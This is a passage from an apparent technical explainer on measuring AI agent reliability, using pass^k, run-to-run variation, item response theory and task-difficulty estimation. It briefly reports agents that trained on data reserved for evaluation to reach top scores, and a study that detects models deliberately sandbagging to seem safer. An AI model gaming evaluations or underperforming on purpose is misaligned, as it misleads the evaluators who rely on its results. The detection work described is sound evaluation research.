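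That setting isn't enough to make an agent consistent. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) combined it with temperature zero for three open models that operate a desktop computer. Two became more consistent, but the third got worse, with its pass^3 falling from 22.2% to 16.6%. All three still had a lower pass^3 than average pass rate, so their results varied between runs. The desktop itself can also change, and the researchers found that purely cosmetic changes made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less consistent. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists rate limits, retry rules and graders that rely on approximate matching as other possible sources of variation.

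### How much results vary

A stable total score can hide a lot of variation in individual tasks. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports two runs of a baseline agent on the same 100 tasks, both at temperature zero. The agent solved 88 tasks in the first run and 91 in the second. It failed six tasks it had solved before and solved nine of the 12 it had failed, so 15 outcomes changed while the total rose by three. An evaluator who took a single failure in the first run as evidence that the agent lacked the ability would have had a good chance of being wrong.

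Some agents' results vary much less between attempts. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35. Most of the tasks were apparently well beyond its ability, so repeating them changed little.

Subtracting a study's pass^k from its pass@k gives the share of mixed units, which are tasks with at least one success and at least one failure in k runs. In the coding runs of Bjarnason and colleagues, the model DeepSWE-preview had a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5% with one scaffold, so it would have mixed results on 37.4% of tasks over five runs. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests 12 models on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, counts mixed units directly.

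| Study | Agents and tasks | Runs per unit | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | 22 models, office and software tasks | 3 | 22.5% |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | 17 models, tasks in ten fields | 3 | 21.9% |
| *AeroCopilotBench* | 12 models, cockpit emergencies | 3 | 30.6% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | DeepSWE-preview, coding | 5 | 37.4% |
| *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* | One small agent, coding | 8 | 27.3% |
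| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | Two open models, coding | 10 | 34.8% and 40.6% |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | GPT-5, desktop tasks | 10 | About 42% |

The shares tend to rise with the number of runs, as the formula predicts, so the rows aren't directly comparable. They also depend on how well the tasks match the agent's ability, because almost any agent will look consistent on tasks that are far too hard or far too easy for it.

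*AeroCopilotBench* also compares runs step by step, which gives more direct evidence of slips. When a model skipped a required step in a failed run, the researchers checked whether it had completed that step in either of its other two runs of the same task. It had done so in 44% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, so the models could perform many of the steps they missed.

Run-to-run variation also makes it harder to compare agents. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference between coding agents takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and a one-point difference about 36. A team with only one task of its own is worse off. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. When they compared pairings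 using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

### Are newer models more consistent?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released over about two years on two benchmarks, with five runs per task. One was GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, and the other was a version of τ-Bench without the airline tasks that an earlier audit had found faulty. They scored a model's consistency on each task as

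(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of its runs that succeeded, and then averaged over tasks. A task that the model always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that it passes half the time scores 0. Consistency was low across all the models. A broader measure of reliability, which also covers how models cope with changed conditions and whether their confidence matches their results, improved only slightly over the two years. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

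The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task, which makes their runs more varied. A simpler explanation may be that the consistency formula gives the top score to a model that fails every time. If a model goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its score falls from 1 to 0, and it recovers only as the model becomes dependable. Consistency scores can therefore stay flat while models improve. Pass^k is a better guide here because a model can't raise it by failing more reliably.

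Kelly and colleagues used a strict measure that counts a question as correct only if a model answers it correctly all 16 times (four versions, four runs each). The top five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, although they got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. Small differences between models also became large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict measure. Some of this is unavoidable, because 16 chances to fail will magnify any error rate. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

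The gap is wider on harder tasks. On *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, models' scores were two to three times as high when at least one of three attempts had to succeed (pass@3) as when all three did (pass^3).

### What a mixed result doesn't prove

One success doesn't prove ability, because the agent may have guessed. On a question with four options, an agent that picks at random has a 56% chance of a mixed result in three runs. Even if a guess works only 5% of the time, ten runs give a 40% chance of at least one success. Running a task more times therefore makes it easier both to find a rare ability and to mistake luck for ability. Evaluators can reduce the problem by using tasks whose answers are practically impossible to guess, and by reading the successful run.

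How the agent reached the answer matters, but an untidy route doesn't necessarily mean it guessed. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) classed 10.7% of 1,136 successful coding runs as "Lucky Passes", and the rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% between models. These runs included blind retries, changes that undid earlier progress, and fixes that the agent never checked. Many people also write working code by trial and error, so such a run may still show that the agent can do the task. It's a weaker sign that the agent could do it again, or where mistakes have serious consequences.

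An agent can also succeed by breaking the rules. In ten of the 312 runs in Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, the agent trained on data reserved for evaluation or used information from the batch of flights it was scoring. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores, so judging the agents by their best run would have rewarded rule-breaking.

Mixed results may also come from the grader. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) uses a language model to judge runs. When the model judged the same trajectories three times, two agents' scores had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. Repeating the full runs gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points. The set-ups differed slightly, but the judge may have caused much of the apparent variation in the agents. Graders can be far more consistent. *GameEngineBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on video game software, regraded every submission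 on fresh machines and got the same verdict all 1,210 times.

Ambiguous instructions also produce mixed results, because the agent may choose the reading the grader accepts on one run and another reasonable reading on the next. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions for their desktop tasks to state the success criteria explicitly. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 61.2% to 67.3%. The researchers took the missing details from the grading code, so the new instructions may have made some tasks easier as well as clearer. Still, an evaluator who finds mixed results should check whether the agent followed a different but reasonable reading of the instructions in the failed runs.

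### When every run fails

Most models failed the spatial reasoning question in only one of its four versions, and this pattern was common. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one version of a question only weakly predicted failing the others, whereas a missing skill would produce a stronger link. Among the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the question families with any failure, the model had failures on only one version and answered the other three correctly on all six runs. When every run fails, trying a close variant can therefore reveal more than another repeat.

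Comparing the wrong answers can be more informative than counting the failures. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested whether models could follow coloured paths through an image and report eight colours in order. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave exactly the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. There are too many possible sequences for chance to explain this, so something about the image must have misled the model in the same way each time. More attempts at the same image would be unlikely to help.

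When an agent gives the same "wrong" answer on every run, the agent may be right and the answer key wrong. Repeating the run can't settle which is wrong, but other agents' results can help. If several unrelated agents give that same answer, the key is worth rechecking. If most of them pass, the problem is probably with this agent.

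## Estimating difficulty from many agents' results

How much an agent's pass or fail reveals about a task depends on how good that agent is. A task that only the weakest agents fail is probably easy, while one that the strongest agents also fail is probably either hard or broken. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, therefore warn against measuring a task's difficulty by the share of agents that fail it. They instead use item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing that places test takers (here, agents) and test items (here, tasks) on one scale of ability and difficulty.

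### A scale for agents and tasks

IRT starts from a table with a row for each agent and a column for each task. A cell contains 1 if the agent passed, 0 if it failed, and nothing if it never tried. The simplest version, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty b. The chance that the agent passes is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

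An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. Each extra unit of ability multiplies its odds of passing by about 2.7, so an agent one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time, and an agent three units above it passes 95% of the time.

The Rasch model assumes that an extra unit of ability helps equally on every task. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by giving each task a discrimination a:

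P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

If a is high, agents slightly above the task's difficulty nearly always pass and agents slightly below it nearly always fail. If a is low, ability makes less difference. An agent one unit above the difficulty passes 91% of the time when a is 2.3, but only 62% when a is 0.5. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted this model to results from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, most of which test when a model refuses requests. Discrimination (a) varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark.

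Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, fitted both models to 473 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The two-parameter model fitted better, but the two models' ability estimates had a correlation of 0.995, so the extra parameter hardly affects how agents rank. It can matter a lot for judging one failure, however. In the example above, the agent's chance of failing is 9% on the first task and 38% on the second, although both have the same difficulty.

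### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Evaluators don't know the agents' abilities or the tasks' difficulties in advance, so they have to estimate both from the same table of results. In an invented example, agent A passes task 1 in three runs out of four and task 2 in one run out of four. Its odds of passing are 3 to 1 on task 1 and 1 to 3 on task 2, so its odds are nine times lower on task 2. Agent B passes task 1 half the time and has never tried task 2. The Rasch model assumes that the odds fall by the same factor for every agent, so B's odds on task 2 should be 1 to 9, a 10% chance of passing.

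Task 2 is 2.2 Rasch units (the natural logarithm of nine) harder than task 1. The results determine only gaps like this one, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The scale therefore needs a fixed zero point. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) sets the average ability to zero, which is a common choice. The two-parameter model also needs a fixed unit, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves the probabilities unchanged. Evaluators commonly set the spread of abilities to one.

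Because the agents' average ability is set to zero, a difficulty of 2 can only be interpreted with the list of agents. If an evaluator adds ten weak agents to the table, the average ability falls, and resetting it to zero raises every difficulty even though the tasks haven't changed. Difficulties from two separate tables can't be compared unless the tables share some agents or tasks.

No set of difficulties and abilities fits a real table of results perfectly, so the usual method is to find the values that make the observed table most likely. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) points out that estimating the abilities is straightforward if we know the difficulties, and vice versa. A simple program can therefore start with rough difficulties, estimate the abilities, use those to improve the difficulties, and repeat until the expected number of passes matches the actual number for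 every agent and every task.

If every agent attempts every task equally often, the Rasch model uses only the totals, so it ranks tasks exactly by how often agents fail them. The warning from Sun and colleagues applies when some agents haven't attempted some tasks or when tasks differ in discrimination, and public leaderboards usually have both problems.

Krsteski and Meyer explain that the simple program is fragile because it uses only the gap between ability and difficulty, so an error in one estimate can cause an error in the other. If an agent has attempted just five tasks and got lucky on the first four, its estimated ability will be too high, and its failure on the fifth will make that task look harder than it is. Researchers reduce this problem with priors, which are starting assumptions about how widely abilities and difficulties vary. A prior pulls estimates based on little data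 towards the average.

### How surprising was this failure?

With estimates of θ and b, an evaluator can calculate how surprising a particular result is. The standardised residual compares the result y, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, with the chance of passing:

z = (y − P) / √(P(1 − P)).

An agent with an ability of 1 has a 0.95 probability of passing a task of difficulty −2 and a 0.27 probability of passing one of difficulty 2. If it fails both, the residuals are about −4.5 and −0.6. The first failure calls for investigation, because the agent should almost always pass such an easy task. The second doesn't, because the agent fails tasks that hard nearly three quarters of the time.

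For a failure under the Rasch model, the formula simplifies to z = −exp((θ − b)/2), so the residual depends only on the gap.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of passing | Residual if the agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | −0.4 |
| −1 | 27% | −0.6 |
| 0 | 50% | −1.0 |
| 1 | 73% | −1.6 |
| 2 | 88% | −2.7 |
| 3 | 95% | −4.5 |

A large residual is a good reason to read that trajectory first, but it doesn't prove that something went wrong. A single pass or fail doesn't follow a bell curve, in which a value of −4.5 or lower comes up about once in 300,000 draws. The failure on the easy task had a probability of about 5%, so an agent that attempts 100 such tasks will fail about five of them even if nothing unusual happens.

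The second failure may also have been avoidable, since the agent passes tasks of that difficulty 27% of the time. A small residual means only that the failure fits the pattern of results, so an evaluator who wants to know whether this agent can do this task still has to run the agent on it again.

An evaluator can use residuals without running a large experiment, because an existing leaderboard can supply the task difficulties. Bulut simulated short tests in which a program picked each task to match the current estimate of the agent's ability. After 25 tasks, the ability estimates correlated at 0.98 with those from all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.95 for 25 random tasks. The full benchmark costs $350 to $500 on average, so a short test could save a small team a lot of money.

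Evaluators can also combine all of an agent's results into a person-fit statistic, which measures how unlikely the whole pattern is for an agent of that ability. An agent that fails easy tasks but passes hard ones fits poorly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this statistic to look for a form of sandbagging, in which they instructed models to be as cautious as possible on some harmful requests but not others, to seem safer than they normally are. It flagged at least 80% of these cases, at a threshold that also flags 10% of ordinary models. A model that becomes more cautious on every request is harder to detect because its results resemble those of a model with a different ability. In human testing, strange patterns can also come from cheating or carelessness, so even a very unlikely pattern has several possible explanations.

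### What the fits show about real agents

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) fitted the Rasch model to 250 security tasks. Each task gives the agent an hour to find and repair a vulnerability inserted into a real program. The instructions describe the possible threats but not the vulnerability. To pass, the repair must block the researchers' attacks without breaking the program. Eleven agents attempted every task four times.

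The agents fell into three tiers. On a task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success was 77% for the top tier, 61% for the middle and 42% for the lowest. The strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, had a predicted chance below 50% on each of 66 tasks. That count is uncertain, and mostly fell between 48 and 78 when the researchers refitted the statistical model to 300 resampled versions of the data.

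Agents can still pass some of the 66 tasks rated "above the strongest agent". Claude Opus 5.5 failed all four attempts on 52 of the 250 tasks, so it must have passed at least 14 of the 66 at least once. Only 20 of the 250 tasks had no passes from any agent. An agent with a 40% chance of passing a task has an 87% chance of passing it at least once in four attempts, so a safety argument that treated all 66 tasks as beyond these agents would be badly wrong.

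The results also suggest that a 77% prediction means something closer to "this agent can do about three quarters of tasks like this one" than "this agent has a 77% chance of passing this particular task". If an agent passed each run of a task with a probability of 77%, it would have mixed results over four attempts about 65% of the time. GPT-6 Astra is in the top tier, yet it had mixed results on only 44 of the 250 tasks, or 18%. This comparison is rough, because many tasks are much easier or harder than the median, but the difference is large. GPT-6 Astra apparently passes some tasks reliably and reliably fails others of similar estimated difficulty.

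*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) tested how well IRT predicts individual results on four coding benchmarks. It scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a random successful run is given a higher probability of success than a random failed run. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On SWE-bench Verified, a model fitted to four fifths of the results predicted the remaining fifth with an AUROC of about 0.94.

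They then tried harder cases, where the predictor had no results for an agent, a task or a whole benchmark. For new agents, they added separate estimates for the language model and the scaffold, both of which had appeared in other combinations. For new tasks, they estimated the difficulty from the task's text and files. The last column below gives the score of an IRT model that had all the results, including the hidden ones, so it's roughly the best that this kind of model can do.

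| What was new | Benchmark | Simple averages | Best predictor | IRT with all results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Agent | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Task | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| Whole benchmark | GSO (speeding up software) | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

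Prediction works well when other agents have already attempted the task, and much less well when none have. An evaluator diagnosing a failure on a public benchmark usually has other agents' results to use.

A high AUROC can overstate how good the difficulty estimates are, though. Krsteski and Meyer combined results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks and found that the fitted difficulties gave an AUROC of 0.937. When they treated all tasks as equally difficult, the AUROC was still 0.715, because strong agents pass more often than weak ones whatever the task. This part of the score doesn't help an evaluator work out why one agent failed one task.

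Bulut reports a more relevant figure by comparing tasks within each agent's results. If we pick one task that an agent solved and one it failed, the failed task has the higher estimated difficulty 92% of the time. In the other 8% of pairs, the agent solved the harder task and failed the easier one. The Rasch model can't predict these reversals because it describes each agent with a single number, and it does no better here than ranking the tasks by pass rate.

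### What else the difficulty estimate absorbs

The number b reflects everything that makes agents fail a task. Krsteski and Meyer say this includes whether the task is feasible, how strict the grader is, how familiar the task is to the agents, and noise. They give the example of django-14725, a SWE-bench Verified task that agents passed only 9% of the time. Its estimated difficulty of 2.58 puts it among the hardest tenth of the benchmark, but OpenAI's audit had found that its description left out information the agent needed. The difficulty estimate doesn't distinguish it from a sound task that demands exceptional skill.

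Familiarity with a task lowers its estimated difficulty. The audit found signs that models had seen another task, django-11451, during training. Agents passed it 72% of the time, and its estimated difficulty is below the benchmark's median.

Refusals can also raise a task's estimated difficulty. In CWE-bench, an attempt counts as a failure if the model's provider declines the request, for example because a safety filter blocks it. Some security tasks may therefore get high difficulty estimates partly because they look dangerous.

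Broken result files can distort a fit. Bulut checked the files of the 41 runs on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard that also report a total score, and found two that were broken. One run reported solving 69.6% of the tasks, but its file marked every task as unsolved. Leaving both runs in raised one of the study's variance estimates more than fivefold. The other 127 runs didn't report a total, so Bulut couldn't check them this way.

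IRT does offer some tools for finding broken tasks. One is a four-parameter model, which adds a floor c and a ceiling d:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The floor is the chance of passing by guessing. The ceiling, d, is the highest pass rate any agent can reach. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) uses this model for software agents and treats d as a limit on feasibility. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the ceiling to flag questions that probably have wrong answers in the key. A question is suspect if very capable models keep failing it and weaker models pass it about as often as they do.

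This approach can detect a task's ceiling only after some agents reach it. If only the best few agents ever pass a task, it could be very difficult or have a low ceiling, and the results look the same until much stronger agents attempt it. The method is therefore better at finding broken tasks among the easy and medium ones.

A negative discrimination is another warning sign, because it means stronger agents do worse on the task. But evaluators can hide this sign by accident. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues stabilise their fits with a prior that allows only positive discriminations, so a task on which stronger models do worse would get a value near zero.

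### Tasks that no agent solves

When every agent fails a task, its difficulty b has no finite estimate, because raising b always makes the failures a little more likely. The same is true when every agent passes, because lowering b always makes the passes more likely. This matters in practice because frontier benchmarks usually contain some tasks that nobody has solved. In Bulut's data, 27 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified went unsolved in all 166 runs.

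An evaluator can drop these tasks, as Bulut did for the two-parameter fit, or use a prior to keep the estimate finite, but the prior then largely determines the estimate. Suppose eleven agents of average ability each fail a task four times. If the prior assumes that difficulties have a standard deviation of 1, the estimated difficulty is about 2.7, which gives an average agent a 6% chance of passing. With a standard deviation of 3, the same failures give an estimate of about 4.5 and a 1% chance. That difference would matter a great deal to an attacker with a hundred tries.

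Residuals are also useless for tasks that no agent solves. The estimated difficulty of these tasks is so high that every failure looks unsurprising, so the evaluator gets no signal to investigate. Unsolved tasks are among the most likely to be broken, so they're worth checking by hand. Each CWE-bench task has a reference repair that passes its grader, so the benchmark's 20 unsolved tasks aren't strictly impossible.

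### Few test takers, many of them related

Tests for humans often have thousands of test takers, while evaluations of AI agents may have only a dozen. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI benchmarks typically have fewer test takers and far more items than the standard tools were designed for, and that the models' abilities may form clusters. According to Bulut's summary of the paper's results, 30 test takers are too few to estimate the properties of individual items well.

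A rough calculation shows why. If we knew every agent's ability exactly, the standard error of a task's difficulty under the Rasch model would be about

1 / √(sum of P(1 − P) over the agents).

With eleven agents that each have a 50% chance of passing, the standard error of the difficulty estimate is 0.6, so the 95% interval extends 1.2 units in each direction. An agent whose ability matches the estimated difficulty could then have anywhere from a 23% to a 77% chance of passing. With 100 agents instead of eleven, the standard error falls to 0.2 and the range narrows to between 40% and 60%.

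Adding tasks doesn't solve this. Simulations in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) show that more tasks improve the estimates of models' ability but barely improve the estimates of the tasks' properties. Improving those takes more models. More runs of the same agents don't fully make up for having few agents either. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that repeated runs reduce the noise in one model's results but don't add an independent test taker. If an agent has an unusual weakness, running it 32 times measures that weakness precisely but reveals little about how hard the task is for other agents.

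Estimates of discrimination are especially unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in the first half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the second half. Using priors raised this to 68%.

Sun and colleagues are more optimistic. They estimated difficulties for their non-agentic benchmarks with just 12 language models, chosen to cover a wide range of ability, and ran each model up to 32 times per question. Their estimates were stable when they left out one model at a time. This suggests that the estimates don't depend heavily on any single model, but it doesn't show that a different 12 would produce the same estimates. If all 12 share a weakness, leaving one out would change very little.

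Shared weaknesses are a serious concern because many agents are closely related. Bulut's 166 runs used 111 language models, counting undisclosed ones separately, and 39 of the runs used the same scaffold. Different companies' models also learn from much of the same public text and code. If they all misread a phrase in a task, the task's estimated difficulty will be high. For the spatial reasoning question from Kelly and colleagues, IRT would give a high difficulty to the version that most models failed and a low one to its three near-identical siblings. These estimates would be accurate for those models, but the difference would reflect the wording more than the reasoning.

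Standard IRT also assumes that once we account for ability and difficulty, the remaining variation in results is independent noise. As Jo and Wilson warn, AI systems' errors often aren't independent.

### One ability or several

The models so far describe each agent's ability with a single number. This works well, judging by the high AUROC scores above, and Jo and Wilson cite research suggesting that language models may have something like a general intelligence factor. But an agent can be good at one kind of task and poor at another, and a single number averages the two. Its failures on the second kind will look surprising, although the agent may simply lack the skill.

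CWE-bench shows signs of this. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are three points apart in average pass rate. Yet with four attempts at each task, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and GPT-6 Astra passed 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The leading agent also changed with the programming language and the type of vulnerability. Some of these changes are probably chance, since each type has only 17 to 40 tasks, but the 50 tasks that only one of the two agents passed are harder to attribute to chance.

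Studies of other abilities also suggest that models differ in more than one underlying ability. In the safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed, one underlying factor explained 47% of the variation between models and three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a higher "ability" on one benchmark went with a lower one on another. This study measured behaviour more than skill, so it's only indirect evidence about agents. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) is more directly relevant, and reports evidence that language models have two distinct planning abilities.

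IRT can model several abilities by giving each agent a score for each ability and each task a weight for each ability. But the extra parameters need more data, and the shortage of agents already limits the version with one ability. A simpler check is to calculate an agent's average residual for each type of task. If nearly all of its surprising failures are in one type, such as authentication code, it probably lacks a skill there. If they're scattered across the benchmark, slips are a more likely explanation.

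### A probability without a cause

IRT uses only the table of passes and fails, so it can't show whether a single failure came from an avoidable mistake or a lack of ability. A residual of −4.5 is the same whether the agent misread a line, lost its connection, refused the task or failed on purpose. A residual of −0.6 might come from an agent that couldn't do the task, an agent that could but made a mistake, or a broken grader that made the task look hard for everyone.

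In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to language models' results on logic problems. They also built a checker that ignores trivial notation errors and finds the first real error in each proof. With it, they found that frontier models often had a good strategy for the proof but executed it badly. Pass/fail results alone can't distinguish these models from ones that had no idea how to begin.

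A deeper objection is that IRT assumes a particular theory of capability. Jo and Wilson contrast it with two others, one that defines capability as average performance and one that uses skill-based models with fixed slip and guess probabilities. Average performance counts every task equally. In IRT, capability is a hidden quantity that makes success more or less likely, and two models with the same accuracy can get different abilities if they failed different questions. (When both answered the same questions, this requires the two-parameter model.) Jo and Wilson don't consider any of these theories correct in general. They ask evaluators to state which one they're using and check whether their conclusions hold under another.

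The choice of model affects how an evaluator interprets a capable agent's failures on easy tasks. Under the Rasch model, an agent six units above a task's difficulty should fail about once in 400 runs, and that rate keeps falling towards zero as the agent improves. Under a skill-based model with a slip rate of 5%, it should fail once in 20 runs, however good it gets. If the agent does fail once in 20 runs, an evaluator using the Rasch model will look for a hidden cause, while one using the skill-based model will treat the failure as an ordinary slip.

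Evaluators can test this by checking whether strong agents' failure rate on easy tasks levels off above zero, which would mean the ceiling d is below 1. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that adding a slip parameter didn't improve the fit enough to justify including it on any of their eight benchmarks. But the tasks in those benchmarks each require only one short response. An agent that works through hundreds of steps has many more chances to slip, so the result may well be different for agents.

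## Judging difficulty without the agents' results

Pass rates can't fully explain why agents fail. Item response theory gives a task a high difficulty because agents failed it, so saying that they failed because the task was hard only repeats the observation. Using other agents' results only partly solves this problem, because all the agents may share a weakness or face the same broken grader. The alternative is a measure that doesn't depend on whether agents pass the task, such as the time a person needs to complete it, its author's difficulty rating, or the difficulty a statistical model predicts from its text.

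### How long the task takes a person

METR measures difficulty by the time skilled people need to complete a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) applied this to 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. For each agent, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time t:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

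Here h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, but the relationship is loose. When Krsteski and Meyer used IRT difficulties to predict human times for 1,676 tasks, the rank correlation was only 0.42. Liu and colleagues, as cited by Ge and colleagues, found that IRT difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Both results can be true because a straight line can describe the average well even when individual tasks lie far from it.

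METR's own data also suggest that tasks that take humans the same amount of time differ a lot in how hard they are for a given agent. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of cases where an agent attempted the same task several times. All the runs had the same result in 83% of these cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, points out that people quickly do some spatial reasoning tasks that AI can't solve, while AI quickly does rote mathematics that would take people an extremely long time. Kelly and colleagues found a similar reversal on short questions. METR's researchers read failed runs and noticed that agents also struggled when a task gave no clear feedback or when they had to look for information. Two one-hour tasks can differ greatly in both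 respects.

People also fail tasks, which complicates using completion time to measure difficulty. Ord reads METR's chart as showing a human success rate of about 50% on tasks that take an hour and a half. If only successful attempts count towards a task's length, a task that most people give up on can look no harder than one that everyone finishes in the same time.

### Authors' ratings and predictions from text

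Task authors often sort their tasks into easy, medium and hard. These ratings take little effort, but the author already knows the solution and is probably thinking of what people, rather than agents, would find hard.

Even a precise difficulty rating can mislead. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) sets the difficulty of puzzles by the number of pieces, which determines the number of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. The researchers suspect that the model saw few larger river-crossing puzzles in training because they are rare on the web. They therefore use size mainly to compare versions of the same puzzle, which is a sensible limit for all task authors' ratings.

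Krsteski and Meyer tried to predict difficulty from the task's description before any agent attempts it. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write out its reasoning about each task, then had a much smaller model read that reasoning token by token. At each point they calculated the small model's uncertainty about the next token, using the entropy

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the probability the model assigns to token v. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and rises as it spreads its probability over more candidates. The researchers also tried the length of the description and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Their fullest version combined all of these with the entropy from four more small models and some facts about the benchmark.

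A regression was then trained on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks to predict IRT difficulty from these features. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted difficulty and the IRT estimate. A benchmark is "familiar" if the training data included other tasks from it.

| Features | Familiar benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding | 0.107 | 0.017 |
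| Entropy, one small model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

These correlations are high enough to help sort a large batch of new tasks, but too low to judge a single one. In a variant of the test, the full predictor picked the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark 68% of the time when the benchmark was familiar and 60% when it was new, compared with 50% for random guessing. However, Krsteski and Meyer estimate that the method uses 25 times fewer tokens than running ten attempts at each task.

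Predictions improve when they are based on more than the problem statement. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate coding tasks on features such as how much specialist knowledge they require, then used the ratings to predict which agents would pass which tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.786 when the model was given only the problem statement, and 0.845 when it was also given the tests, the reference solution and the existing code.

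Neither method is fully independent of agents' results, since both learn from IRT difficulties, which come from agents' results on other tasks. For example, agents may often fail vaguely worded tasks because the graders reject reasonable interpretations. A predictor trained on those results will learn that vague wording makes a task hard. It will then rate the faulty tasks as hard, and agents' failures on them will look expected.

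### Tasks that are harder or easier than predicted

Krsteski and Meyer suggest using the gap between observed and predicted difficulty to find faulty tasks. They rescale difficulties so that each benchmark has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then subtract the predicted difficulty from the observed one to get a residual. A large positive residual means the task was much harder for agents than predicted from its description, so it may have a fault. A large negative residual means it was much easier, perhaps because it was in the models' training data.

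The two Django tasks from OpenAI's audit illustrate this, and their residuals have the expected signs. Both had a predicted difficulty of 0.05. The task with the incomplete description, django-14725, had an observed difficulty of 1.46, so its residual was +1.41. The familiar task, django-11451, had an observed difficulty of −0.51, so its residual was −0.56.

This is weak evidence for the method. The prediction was the same for both tasks and close to the average, so the residuals add almost nothing to the pass rates. The residuals also aren't very unusual. If we treat 0.399 as an ordinary correlation, the residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.92. If they follow a bell curve, around 6% of tasks would have a residual of at least +1.41 and around 27% would have one of −0.56 or lower, or about 30 and 135 tasks in a benchmark of 500. An evaluator could reasonably audit the 30 first, but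 most of the 135 are probably prediction errors.

### Length as a source of difficulty

A task can be hard just because it's long. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then p^n.

| Steps | p = 99% | p = 99.9% | p = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
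| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

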